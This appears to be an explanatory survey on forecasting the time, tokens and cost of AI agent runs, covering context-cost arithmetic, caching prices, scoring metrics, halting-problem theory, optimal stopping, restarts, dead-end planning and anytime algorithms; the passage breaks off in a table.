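# Forecasting how long AI agent tasks will take before they run

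## What is forecast: the time, tokens and cost of an agent run

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. People use agents to repair programs, analyse data, edit documents and carry out whole research projects, and a single task can take anywhere from a few seconds to several days. Forecasting an agent run means estimating how long it will take and what it will cost, preferably before it starts.

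A harness is the software that gives the model its tools, keeps the history of the work and carries out the model's tool calls, which are its requests to use a tool. Codex from OpenAI and Claude Code from Anthropic are harnesses mainly for programming, and OpenHands is an open-source harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex works. The harness combines the user's instruction, descriptions of the available tools and a few facts about the computer into a text, which it sends to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a final message.

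Each request to the model is a call, and the text the model reads in that call is its context. A run is one attempt at the task, from the first instruction until the agent stops or somebody stops it. It may take a handful of calls or hundreds. The basic loop doesn't check whether the work is correct. The agent stops when the model's output contains no tool request, which may happen before the work is done, long after, or never.

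Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, according to the estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output. When a long run approaches that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction, and continues.

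### Four quantities

Wall-clock time is the time between the start and end of a run. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of 222 tasks, measured it with a timer outside the agent's reach that started when the agent received the task and stopped when its session ended. This measurement includes the time the model spends writing, the time its tools spend running, and any waiting in between. If nobody has set a duration or a limit, it is the agent's natural runtime on that task.

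Tokens measure how much text the model processes. If the model reads the same file in 30 calls, the file's tokens count 30 times. Token counts for the same text also differ between models, because models split text differently. Anthropic warns that its tokenizer for Opus 4.7 and later models may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text.

The monetary cost of a run is mostly the tokens used multiplied by their prices. Human completion time is how long a skilled person would need for the task, and time-horizon benchmarks use it as a proxy for difficulty. Knowing that a task takes a person eight hours doesn't tell us how long the agent will run. Human time is also a loose guide to the agent's effort, because *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found only a modest association between experts' ratings of difficulty and the tokens agents used.

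Time, tokens and cost don't always rise together either. A test suite that runs for half an hour adds 30 minutes to a run but almost no tokens, while opening a large file adds thousands of tokens almost instantly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a fast mode in which the model generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price per token. An agent can also divide a task among other agents that work in parallel; according to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand. The run's token count then includes the tokens of every agent, but its wall-clock time depends on the slowest one.

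### Why nobody knows the totals at the start

The number of calls is the largest unknown. *AgentDecarbonizer* (Yan, Li and Liu, 2026) ran 60 everyday tasks, such as summarising papers and debugging code, with GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Some took 8 calls or fewer, and one took 103. Execution time largely followed the number of calls.

The number of calls an agent makes depends on what its tools return. If a coding agent's tests pass after the first edit, it may finish at once; if they fail, it reads more files, edits again and reruns the tests. A conventional multi-step program often has a plan that a scheduler can inspect in advance. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) points out that an open-ended agent has no complete plan before it starts, because its later calls depend on the results of earlier ones.

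An agent run also depends partly on chance. A model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so two runs of the same task can diverge after a few words and then try different fixes. Bai and colleagues found that some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as other runs of the same task.

Wall-clock time is also uncertain because the speed at which the provider serves the model varies with the hardware and the service the user has chosen. The model cannot observe that speed directly. As Garikaparthi (2026) notes in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, it processes tokens and receives no direct signal of elapsed time. Specialised hardware makes the link between a task's difficulty and its duration even less direct. A forecast in minutes therefore requires a guess about both the amount of work and the serving speed.

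Human completion time is uncertain because nobody has measured it for many tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems often used in this field, comes with experts' estimates in broad bands such as "15 minutes to 1 hour".

Open-ended tasks add a different difficulty because they have no point at which the work is complete. With a task like "Make this program faster", there is always more to optimise. The natural runtime therefore depends on when the agent stops, so forecasting it means predicting when that agent tends to stop.

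### Why cost grows faster than the number of calls

Because the harness sends the accumulated history with every call, a run twice as long costs more than twice as much. Suppose the context starts at 10,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000, partly the model's own output and partly tool results. The first call reads 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000, the third 14,000. Over *n* calls the model reads

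10,000 × *n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens. For 20 calls that makes 580,000, and for 40 calls 1,960,000, which is 3.4 times as many. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls and eventually swamps the first. Bai and colleagues describe the growth of input tokens as exponential, but with steady additions it is quadratic, which is also how Bolin describes the data that Codex sends.

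The number of input tokens an addition to the context contributes therefore depends on when it arrives. Ouyang and colleagues build their forecasting method on this fact. If one stretch of a run lengthens the context by *g* tokens and *n* calls follow, those calls together read *n* × *g* additional tokens. A tool result of 5,000 tokens that arrives after call 5 of a 40-call run is read 35 times, for 175,000 input tokens. The same result after call 35 adds only 25,000. An agent that opens a huge log file early makes every later call more expensive, and no one could have predicted this from the task description.

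Real runs roughly follow this pattern. In the 60 tasks that Yan and colleagues ran, 99.1% of all tokens were input. The smallest task used 52,000 tokens in at most 8 calls and the largest used 8.4 million in 103, an increase of about 160-fold in tokens, which is more than the additional calls alone can explain. The amount of text added also varies from call to call. When Bai and colleagues traced a single run call by call, the cost of re-reading old context rose smoothly, while the spikes came from actions that brought in or produced new text, such as viewing files, running tests and writing scripts. Compaction interrupts the growth by shortening the context, which then starts to grow again.

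### Prices and caching

Providers soften this arithmetic by caching. When a call begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the computation and charge much less for that part. Bills therefore distinguish new input, cached input and output. Output is the dearest because the model has to produce it one token at a time, whereas it can process input in parallel. These are standard list prices in dollars per million tokens, from Anthropic's pages and from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, as of October and November 2026:

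| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |

Storing text in the cache costs extra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to keep text for 30 minutes. Take the example above again, and assume that 500 of the 2,000 tokens each call adds are output, that the cache always works and that all new input goes into it at the $10 rate:

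| Calls | Input tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 580,000 | $5.04 | $1.09 |
| 40 | 1,960,000 | $16.48 | $2.43 |
| 100 | 10,900,000 | $89.20 | $8.36 |

With cache hits, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation, as Bolin writes, but the user's bill still has a quadratic part because the user is charged for every cached token each time the model reads it. In this example, re-reading makes up 19% of the bill at 20 calls and 51% at 100. Bai and colleagues found that cached reads were the largest cost in every phase of the work with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model with a smaller discount.

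Cached text can also be lost during a run. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes or an hour, depending on what the user pays, so a slow tool can force the provider to process the whole context again. At the GPT-6.2 Astra prices above, the old part of the context then costs 25 times as much for one call. Changing the model or the set of tools in the middle of a run has the same effect. Bolin recalls a bug in Codex that caused cache misses by listing some tools in an inconsistent order. Because harnesses differ in how well they preserve the cache, the same work can cost more in one than in another.

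A few charges depend directly on time. Anthropic adds $0.08 per hour of running time for agents it hosts. In its example, a one-hour session with 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens on Claude Opus 5 costs about 70 cents, including 8 cents for the hour. Fifty thousand input tokens is very little for an hour of agent work; the smallest of the 60 OpenClaw tasks used about that many. Prices also change quickly. GPT-6 Astra costs $1.00 per million cached tokens and its successor $0.40, so a forecast in tokens, split by type, stays meaningful longer than one in dollars.

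### Who needs a forecast, and when

Bai and colleagues observe that users learn the final cost of an agent run only when it is over, and that they pay even if it fails. Providers would like forecasts so they can design price plans, enforce budget caps and warn customers before a run becomes too expensive. A rough forecast may be enough for these purposes, since a user deciding whether to approve a run needs to know whether it will cost $2 or $200, and a difference of $1 hardly matters.

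For scheduling work before a deadline, a safe upper bound on runtime is more useful than an average. AgentDecarbonizer, which Yan and colleagues built, postpones agents' work to hours when the electricity supply emits less carbon. It divides the estimated runtime into 15-minute blocks and places them in the cleanest slots before the user's deadline. The plan is sure to meet the deadline only if the estimate covers the real runtime, so the system deliberately estimates high. But the estimate shouldn't be far too high, because each surplus block uses up slack, and the carbon savings depend on slack. Compared with a policy that simply picks the cleanest grid at the start, the system cut estimated emissions by 37.5% with a 24-hour deadline and by 3.3% with a 3-hour one.

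An agent that delegates ten subtasks also has to decide how long to wait for the slowest and when to start a replacement. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* argues more generally that a system cannot schedule itself reliably if it cannot estimate how long its own actions will take.

All of them can use a forecast before the start, and some can also use one that changes during the run. These are separate problems, because after call *k* the harness has counted the tokens used so far and only the remainder needs forecasting. Late revisions almost always look accurate because so little remains to be forecast. If a run has used 900,000 tokens and will use 100,000 more, an error of 20% in the remainder is an error of 2% in the total. A late revision helps a monitor decide whether to stop the run, but it comes too late to help someone decide whether to start it.

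### How to score a forecast

Suppose someone forecasts 30 minutes for each of two runs, and the first takes 10 minutes and the second 60. The first forecast is too high by a factor of 3, and the second is too low by a factor of 2. The typical factor is the geometric mean of these misses, here the square root of 3 × 2, or 2.45. A perfect forecaster scores 1. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko use this measure and call it "deviation". Because it treats misses in both directions alike, they also report the geometric mean of forecast divided by runtime. In the example this is 1.22, which means the forecasts are somewhat too high on balance.

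If both runs were attempts at the same task, any single forecast between 10 and 60 minutes would give the same 2.45, and any forecast outside that range would give a worse score. Chance variation between runs therefore sets a minimum error for any forecaster.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the error in the original units, here 25 minutes. It is useful for budgets but hard to compare across tasks. Ouyang and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 32,200 tokens for one of their tests and 8,000 for another. The first error is larger in tokens but smaller relative to average consumption on its set of tasks, at 4.2% against 15.8% for the second.

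Slope describes how strongly forecasts respond to real differences in length. To find it, one fits the line

log(forecast) = *a* + *b* × log(runtime)

and reads off *b*. In the example *b* is 0, because the forecast was 30 minutes both times. A slope of 0.5 means that when one task takes 100 times as long as another, its forecast is only 10 times as long. A slope of 1 means that forecasts grow in proportion, though they may all be three times too high.

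Most of these studies use Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely forecasts and true values follow a straight line. It doesn't depend on scale, so forecasts that are always a tenth of the real cost have a correlation of 1. Those forecasts would be useless for setting a budget but could still be used to pick out the expensive tasks.

Some forecasters give a range instead of a single number. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside these ranges. If one run takes 60 minutes and another takes 10, a forecast of 15 to 90 minutes for both contains only the first, so coverage is 50%. Ranges given with 90% confidence should have 90% coverage while staying narrow enough to be useful.

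Each of these scores compares a forecast with a true value, which some runs do not have. If someone stops an agent after eight hours, we know only that the run would have taken longer than that. Dropping such runs removes the longest ones from the data and makes agents look faster and more predictable than they are. If the agent would never have finished, there is no runtime to compare with the forecast.

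## Theory: tasks that may never finish

Some runs never finish. The best-known result about them concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. No program can do this correctly in every case.

Alan Turing's 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers* proved that no method can decide whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. That problem converts easily into the halting problem, and textbooks usually credit the paper with proving that the halting problem is undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the paper doesn't discuss halting and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. Stephen Kleene gave the now familiar proof in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

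The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a procedure H takes any program and any input and always correctly returns "halts" or "runs forever". Then we can write a program *q* that takes any program *p* as input and uses H to check whether *p* halts when given its own code. If H returns "halts", *q* loops forever, and if H returns "runs forever", *q* stops. When *q* runs on its own code, it does the opposite of what H returns, so H is wrong and cannot exist.

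Agents can write and run programs, so the result applies to them. A user could ask an agent to run any program and report its output. If a forecaster could always predict correctly whether such a run would end, it would solve the halting problem.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that no single method is right for every program. It doesn't show that any particular program is unpredictable, and it doesn't rule out methods that are right most of the time.

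Running a program for an hour always shows whether it stops within an hour, and the same is true of any other time limit. This is useless as a forecast because it takes as long as the run itself, but it shows that whether a program stops is undecidable only when there is no time limit.

For some classes of programs, it has been possible to determine whether each program will ever halt. Calude, Dinneen and Shu (2002), in *Computing a Glimpse of Randomness*, did this for every program of up to 84 bits on one simple machine. They ran each program for up to 100 instructions and proved that any still running after that would never halt.

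Whether hard cases are rare depends on how one writes and counts programs. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, studied Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape. They found a fast method for deciding whether a machine will halt, with a success rate that approaches 100% as the machines get larger. It works because the tape in their model has a left end, and most randomly chosen machines soon fall off it. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, note that the argument fails if the tape is endless in both directions. They also study programming languages that can express every computation about as briefly as any other language can. They prove that in such a language, every method, even one that can toss coins, gives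 a wrong answer or none for a share of programs that doesn't shrink to zero as programs get longer.

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay (2008) assume a computable probability distribution over running times. They prove that for any small probability, one can calculate a time *T* such that if a program hasn't stopped by *T*, the chance that it ever will is smaller than that probability. The result depends mostly on the assumption, because any probability distribution over times makes very late times rare. In their main example, *T* doesn't even depend on the length of the program.

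Their other result does not require such a distribution. If a program of *N* bits is still running after roughly 2^(2*N*) steps, it can stop only at times that have an unusually short description, and such times become ever rarer. But this threshold is far too large to reach in practice. Calude and Stay cite a 3,484-bit program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For that program, the threshold number of steps has about 2,100 digits. They call such computations hopeless for most interesting conjectures.

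None of these theorems gives the probability that an agent that has been repairing a program for two hours will ever finish. The tasks people give to agents aren't random strings of bits, so the distribution of running times has to come from records of similar runs. But we can still ask the same kind of question about an agent's run, namely how likely it is ever to finish given that it hasn't finished yet.

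### When to give up

A harness can end every run by imposing a time limit, but stopping a run doesn't establish whether the task could have succeeded. An agent stopped after three hours may have been one edit away from the solution or working on something impossible, and the record of the run often looks the same in both cases. Whoever sets the limit has to weigh the chance that a longer run would succeed against the extra time it would take.

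Suppose a task is solvable with probability 0.8. If it is solvable, the time to success follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. If it isn't, the agent works on forever. After *t* hours without success, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the task is solvable:

*p*(*t*) = 0.8e^(−*t*) / (0.8e^(−*t*) + 0.2)

The probability that the task is solvable starts at 0.8, then falls to 0.60 after one hour without success and 0.35 after two. It falls even if the agent has made no visible mistake, because a solvable task would probably have been finished by then.

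Deciding when to stop requires the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. For a task known to be solvable, the exponential distribution has a constant hazard of 1 per hour, or about 1 in 60 for each minute. Because this task may be unsolvable, its hazard of success is only *p*(*t*) per hour, which falls as the wait goes on.

Now let success be worth $100 and an hour of running cost $20. One more minute costs 33 cents, and it brings success with a probability of about *p*(*t*)/60. The minute is worth paying for as long as

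$100 × *p*(*t*) > $20,

that is, until *p*(*t*) falls to 0.2. This happens after 2.77 hours. The money spent up to then doesn't enter the calculation, since stopping won't bring it back. The following table compares this limit with others:

| Time limit | Chance of success | Average cost | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 51% | $14.11 | $36.46 |
| 2 hours | 69% | $21.83 | $47.34 |
| 2.77 hours | 75% | $26.09 | $48.91 |
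| 4 hours | 79% | $31.71 | $46.83 |
| 10 hours | 80% | $56.00 | $24.00 |

The gain hardly changes for limits between two and four hours, so the limit needn't be exact. With no limit, the average cost would be infinite, and any limit beyond 16 hours loses money on average. At the best limit, a quarter of runs fail, and a fifth of those failures would have succeeded with more time. An optimal rule abandons some solvable tasks because identifying them would cost more than they are worth.

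Increasing the reward tenfold less than doubles how long the agent should keep trying. If success is worth $1,000, the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the agent should stop after 5.28 hours. The increase is small because the probability that the task is solvable falls so quickly over time.

Comparing the next minute's cost with its benefit works here because the hazard only falls, so once a minute isn't worth its cost, no later minute will be. In other runs the hazard can rise. An agent waiting for a three-hour build has almost no chance of success until the build ends, so this rule would stop it at once. In such cases one has to compare whole plans, such as "wait for the build and then 20 minutes more". The cost per hour may also rise during a run because each call re-reads a longer context, which is a reason to stop earlier. The example also treats an unfinished task as worthless,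 which is wrong for anytime algorithms because their partial results are usable.

### Long tails

The exponential distribution has a convenient property that real runs may lack. If the task is solvable, the expected remaining time is always one hour, however long the agent has already worked. With a heavy-tailed distribution, a long wait is a sign of a longer wait to come. The probability that a run takes longer than *x* then falls only as a power of *x*:

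P(*X* > *x*) ≈ *Cx*^(−α), with α between 0 and 2

The smaller α is, the more common very long runs are. When α is between 1 and 2, the distribution has a finite mean but an infinite variance. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too.

In another version of the same task, the chance that a solvable task is still unfinished after *t* hours is 1/(1 + *t*). The hazard at time *t* is also 1/(1 + *t*) per hour, so it starts at 1, as before, but falls as the task runs. Half of solvable tasks finish within an hour. Of those still unfinished after nine hours, half need at least ten more.

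After two hours without success, the probability that the task is solvable is now 0.57, compared with 0.35 in the exponential case. The agent should still stop sooner than in that case, after 1.90 hours, when the task is more likely solvable than not, because the hazard is too low to justify spending $20 an hour. If success is worth $1,000, the agent should continue for longer than in the exponential case, 11.28 hours instead of 5.28. Under a heavy tail, late successes keep arriving slowly, and a large enough reward justifies waiting for them.

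So deciding whether to continue requires knowing both how likely the task is to be solvable and how fast the remaining probability of success accumulates as the agent keeps running.

Heavy tails in running times are well documented for one kind of program, which solves puzzles such as timetables by filling in one value at a time and going back to an earlier choice when it gets stuck, a step called a backtrack. Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997), in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, believed they were the first to find heavy tails in a purely computational setting. In a longer study, *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) made some of the program's choices random and ran it on the same problem up to 10,000 times.

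One problem was to complete a partly filled square of symbols so that no symbol repeated in a row or column. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000. On a school timetable, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, while 5% hadn't finished after a million. Estimates of α for eight combinations of problem and solver ranged from 0.10 to 0.67, all in the range where the mean is infinite. A finite search can't actually have an infinite mean, but the upper limit is so large that practical runs rarely reach it.

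When running times have a heavy tail, the average of past runs depends mostly on how long the longest one happened to be. As Gomes and colleagues added more runs, the median settled quickly but the average didn't, because an occasional enormous run pulled it up. A forecast for such tasks should therefore give the median and the chance of exceeding some limit, rather than the average.

Gomes and colleagues attribute the long runs to bad early choices. In many problems, a few critical values largely determine the rest. If the program fixes unimportant values first and gets one wrong, it may search an enormous number of combinations that can't lead to a solution. An agent that misreads a bug in its third call might be in a similar position, because the misreading stays in its context, but this is only an analogy. Even among the search programs, heavy tails didn't appear on problems without a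 solution or in a solver that starts with a complete guess and improves it by small changes.

### Restarts

If long runs result from bad luck early on, abandoning a run and starting again can save time. Suppose a run takes either 10 minutes or 1,000 minutes with equal chance. Waiting for it to finish takes 505 minutes on average. Restarting whenever a run hasn't finished after 10 minutes averages only 20 minutes in total, because each attempt has an even chance of success and so two attempts are needed on average.

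In general, if each attempt stops after a cutoff *c*, the expected total time is

E[min(*X*, *c*)] / P(*X* ≤ *c*),

the average length of an attempt divided by its chance of success. In the example, a cutoff of 100 minutes gives 55/0.5 = 110 minutes. A cutoff of 9 minutes never succeeds.

For an exponential distribution, this formula gives the same answer for every cutoff, so restarting makes no difference. Restarting helps when the hazard falls over time. In the heavy-tailed example above, a solvable task has an infinite mean time to success, and restarting every hour reduces that mean to 1.39 hours.

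Restarting a solver can save a great deal of time. On a logistics problem about moving packages by truck and aircraft, Gomes and colleagues found that about 70% of runs without restarts had failed to find a solution after 100,000 backtracks. When they restarted the solver every 16 backtracks, only about 5% of runs were still unsolved after 5,000 backtracks in total. The solver needed an average of 1,861 backtracks with a cutoff of 16, but 147,816 with a cutoff of 4 and 307,550 with a cutoff of 128,000. Restarts reduced the solution time for this problem from 108 minutes to 95 seconds. With restarts, a circuit-design problem that the original solver hadn't finished in 24 hours took 165 seconds on average. On a block-stacking problem without a heavy tail, the time fell only from 30 minutes to 23.

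These researchers could choose a good cutoff because they had run the same problem many times. When the distribution is known, a fixed cutoff is the best possible schedule. When it isn't, one can use a schedule that Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman published in 1993. The attempts have the lengths

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

in whatever unit one chooses. Each time two attempts of one length are complete, an attempt of twice that length follows. The schedule spends about the same total time on each length, so it can't waste too much on any wrong one.

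*Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) restates the guarantee in terms of ℓ, the lowest expected time achievable with full knowledge of the distribution. The schedule's expected time is at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ, whatever the distribution. Up to a constant factor, ℓ is the smallest value of *Q*(*q*)/*q*, where *Q*(*q*) is the time by which a share *q* of runs finish. In the example, half of the runs finish within 10 minutes, so *Q*(0.5)/0.5 = 10/0.5 = 20 minutes, which is exactly the expected time of the best restart plan.

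With a unit of one minute, the Luby schedule takes about 137 minutes on average in this example, nearly seven times the optimum but far less than 505. It spends 64 minutes on attempts that are too short before it first allows one of 16 minutes. Gomes and colleagues also found that the schedule often converged too slowly in practice. It assumes no prior knowledge and unlimited time, but most users have some knowledge and little time. A middle course is to learn the schedule from earlier problems. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) develops methods for choosing one schedule for a whole set of problems, even if their running times follow different distributions.

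These calculations all assume attempts are independent. In the solvers that Gomes and colleagues restarted, each attempt used new random numbers and kept nothing from the previous one. The chance of failing *n* times in a row was therefore the chance of failing once, raised to the power *n*, and the heavy tail disappeared.

This assumption is doubtful for agents, because attempts by the same model share its knowledge and blind spots and start from the same instruction. In the earlier example, the running time might depend only on the task, with half of all tasks always taking 10 minutes and the other half always taking 1,000. A table of past running times with one run per task would look the same as before. Waiting for each run to finish would still take 505 minutes on average, but restarting every 10 minutes would never finish the long tasks.

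Failed attempts help show whether a task's running time is random on each attempt or determined by the task. Suppose both explanations are equally likely at first. If the time is random and each attempt has an even chance of success, the probability of three failures in a row is 1/8. If the task determines the time and half of tasks are long, the probability is 1/2, because every attempt at a long task fails. After three failures, the probability that another restart has an even chance of success is only 20%, so letting the next attempt run on makes more sense. Learning which explanation holds before starting requires repeated runs of the same tasks. Bai and colleagues found that token use on a single task could vary 30-fold, which suggests that chance plays a real part in agent runs but doesn't show that the long runs would have been short on a second try.

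A restart also throws away useful work. An agent that has spent an hour finding the right files may need that hour again unless the new attempt receives its notes. But the notes may contain the mistake that caused the trouble, and the new attempt may then repeat it. This trade-off applies during the run to any monitor that stops or restarts real agents.

### Planning with dead ends

So far each task has been solvable or unsolvable from the start. An agent can also make a solvable task unsolvable, for example by deleting the only copy of the data it needs. Planning theory calls the resulting state a dead end, meaning that no sequence of actions leads from it to the goal.

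The standard model is the stochastic shortest path problem. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the cost of every action, and the probabilities of the states that may follow. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state. The aim is to find the policy that reaches the goal at the lowest expected cost. If *J*(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from state *s*, then

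*J*(*s*) = min over actions *a* of [*C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *J*(*s*′)]

where *C* is the cost of the action, *T* is the probability that it leads to state *s*′, and the sum runs over all states *s*′. The usual method of solution begins with guesses for all the costs and applies this equation again and again until they stop changing. The model assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state.

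Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, worked out what to do when that assumption fails. (Shortest-path problems are a type of Markov decision process, or MDP.) In a dead end, costs continue and the goal is never reached, so the expected cost is infinite, as it is for every state that might lead there. Suppose a policy reaches the goal for $5 in 99% of cases and enters a dead end in the other 1%. Its expected cost is 0.99 × $5 + 0.01 × ∞, which is infinite. A policy that fails 99% of the time also has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to choose between them. The solution method fails too, because its cost estimates for dead ends keep growing. The same arithmetic applies to natural runtime. If there is any chance that an agent will work forever, its expected runtime is infinite.

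One repair is to put a finite price *D* on failure. The obvious version charges *D* whenever the agent enters a dead end, but it has an odd flaw. Imagine a state with a single action that costs ε(*D* + 1) and leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. Its expected cost is

ε(*D* + 1) + (1 − ε)*D* = *D* + ε.

This state, from which success is still possible, would count as worse than a dead end, and raising *D* wouldn't change that. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state for a penalty of *D*. Every state's expected cost is then finite and at most *D*, so the standard methods work again once the equation includes the option to give up. The rule for giving up after 2.77 hours has the same structure, with the $100 that the user forgoes as the penalty and the current probability that the task is solvable as the state.

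The penalty *D* determines how much risk is acceptable. In an example from the same paper, a risky action costs 1 and leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal chance, while a safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal. The risky action has an expected cost of 1 + *D*/2. If *D* is below 2, giving up immediately has the lowest expected cost. Between 2 and 4 the risky action is best, and above 4 the safe one is. At exactly 4 the two actions have the same expected cost, although the risky one succeeds half the time and the safe one always does, so options with equal expected costs can have very different chances of success.

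The other repair treats failure as infinitely bad, as it is for climbers who may die on a mountain. It finds the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then picks the one with the lowest expected cost, counting only successful attempts. This always gives a definite answer, but it favors even the slightest increase in the chance of success, whatever the cost. Few users would pay a thousand dollars to raise an agent's chance from 90% to 90.1%. The expected cost also leaves out failed runs, which users still have to pay for.

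Kolobov and colleagues prove that the two repairs select the same policies once *D* is large enough. On 21 problems from planning competitions, a penalty of 500 was sufficient, and the version with a finite penalty was at least ten times faster to solve. The finite penalty also suits most agent tasks better, because users can usually say roughly what a failure would cost them. The second repair still suggests a useful format for forecasts: the probability of success and the expected cost if the run succeeds. A budget would also need the expected cost of a failed run.

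Dead ends can also be hard to recognise. *SixthSense* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2010) describes implicit dead ends, where the agent can still act but can't reach the goal. Planning programs spent much time and memory identifying them, and SixthSense uses machine learning to help. In principle, one can find all dead ends by ignoring costs and calculating the highest achievable probability of success from each state; the dead ends are the states where it is zero. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) also defines dead ends for a particular policy, which are states from which that policy never reaches the goal although another might. This distinction matters when deciding what to do about a stuck language-model agent. If the data it needs are gone, no agent can finish the task, but if it is repeating a fix that doesn't work, a different model or a person may still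 succeed.

These calculations require the transition probabilities *T*, which nobody has for an agent that edits files and runs commands on a real computer. An agent in an implicit dead end can keep calling tools and receiving results, so its harness has no direct sign that the goal can no longer be reached.

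## Theory: algorithms that can be stopped at any time

The calculations about when to give up treated an unfinished task as worthless, but for many tasks partial results are useful. If somebody stops a delivery-route planner after ten minutes, its best route so far is still usable, and another ten minutes would probably have made it shorter. An anytime algorithm has a usable answer whenever somebody stops it and a better one, on average, if it runs longer. Its user needs only a rough idea of how much the answer will improve with more time, and doesn't need to know when the task will be finished.

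Eric Horvitz developed the idea in 1987 as "flexible computation", and Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy developed it in 1988 as "anytime algorithms". Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, call the two models essentially identical. They trace the motive to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1958 for seeking the best decision after accounting for the computation needed to reach it. Zilberstein's 1996 survey, *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, deals mainly with systems that combine several anytime algorithms and must divide time among them. For example, a robot that spends longer working out where it is has less time to plan its route.

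### Performance profiles

A performance profile gives the quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of its running time. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and after *t* minutes is

*Q*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/10).

The first minute adds almost 0.1, and each later minute adds less. If each minute of running also subtracts 0.02 in the same units, continuing is worthwhile as long as the gain per minute, 0.1e^(−*t*/10), exceeds 0.02. This holds until *t* = 10 × ln 5, or about 16.1 minutes.

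| Stop after | Quality | Cost of time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 10 minutes | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 16.1 minutes | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 20 minutes | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 30 minutes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The profile doesn't have to be accurate. If the algorithm is half as fast as the user assumed, the best time to stop is 18.3 minutes, and stopping at 16.1 minutes loses less than 0.01. If it is twice as fast, the best time is 11.5 minutes, and stopping at 16.1 loses 0.03. The same error would be far more serious for a task that produces no result until it is complete, because a limit of half the required time would waste the whole run.

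Real algorithms improve faster on some problems than on others. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore use a probabilistic profile, a table built from past runs that gives the probability of each quality level after each running time. Before the run starts, the user can choose the running time with the highest expected net value. This works well when the rate of improvement is fairly predictable, but when it is less so, it helps to check the results during the run.

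### Interruptible and contract algorithms

The route planner is an interruptible algorithm, because the user can stop it without warning. A contract algorithm also gives better answers when it has more time, but it needs to know its running time in advance. For example, a chess program might use the available time to decide how many moves ahead to search. If the user stops it early, it may have no answer, and if the deadline is extended, it may be unable to use the extra time. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) notes that contract algorithms are nevertheless often easier to design. An agent with a two-hour assignment would resemble a contract algorithm if it spent the first 90 minutes reading and only then began to write. Whether agents keep to such durations would have to be tested.

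Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, showed how to turn any contract algorithm into an interruptible one. Run it with a contract of 1 unit of time, then start again with 2 units, then 4, then 8, and so on. When an interruption comes, return the result of the longest contract that has finished. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a contract ends, when its time is spent but its result isn't available yet:

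| Contract now running | Time when it ends | Longest finished contract just before | Elapsed time divided by that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.88 |

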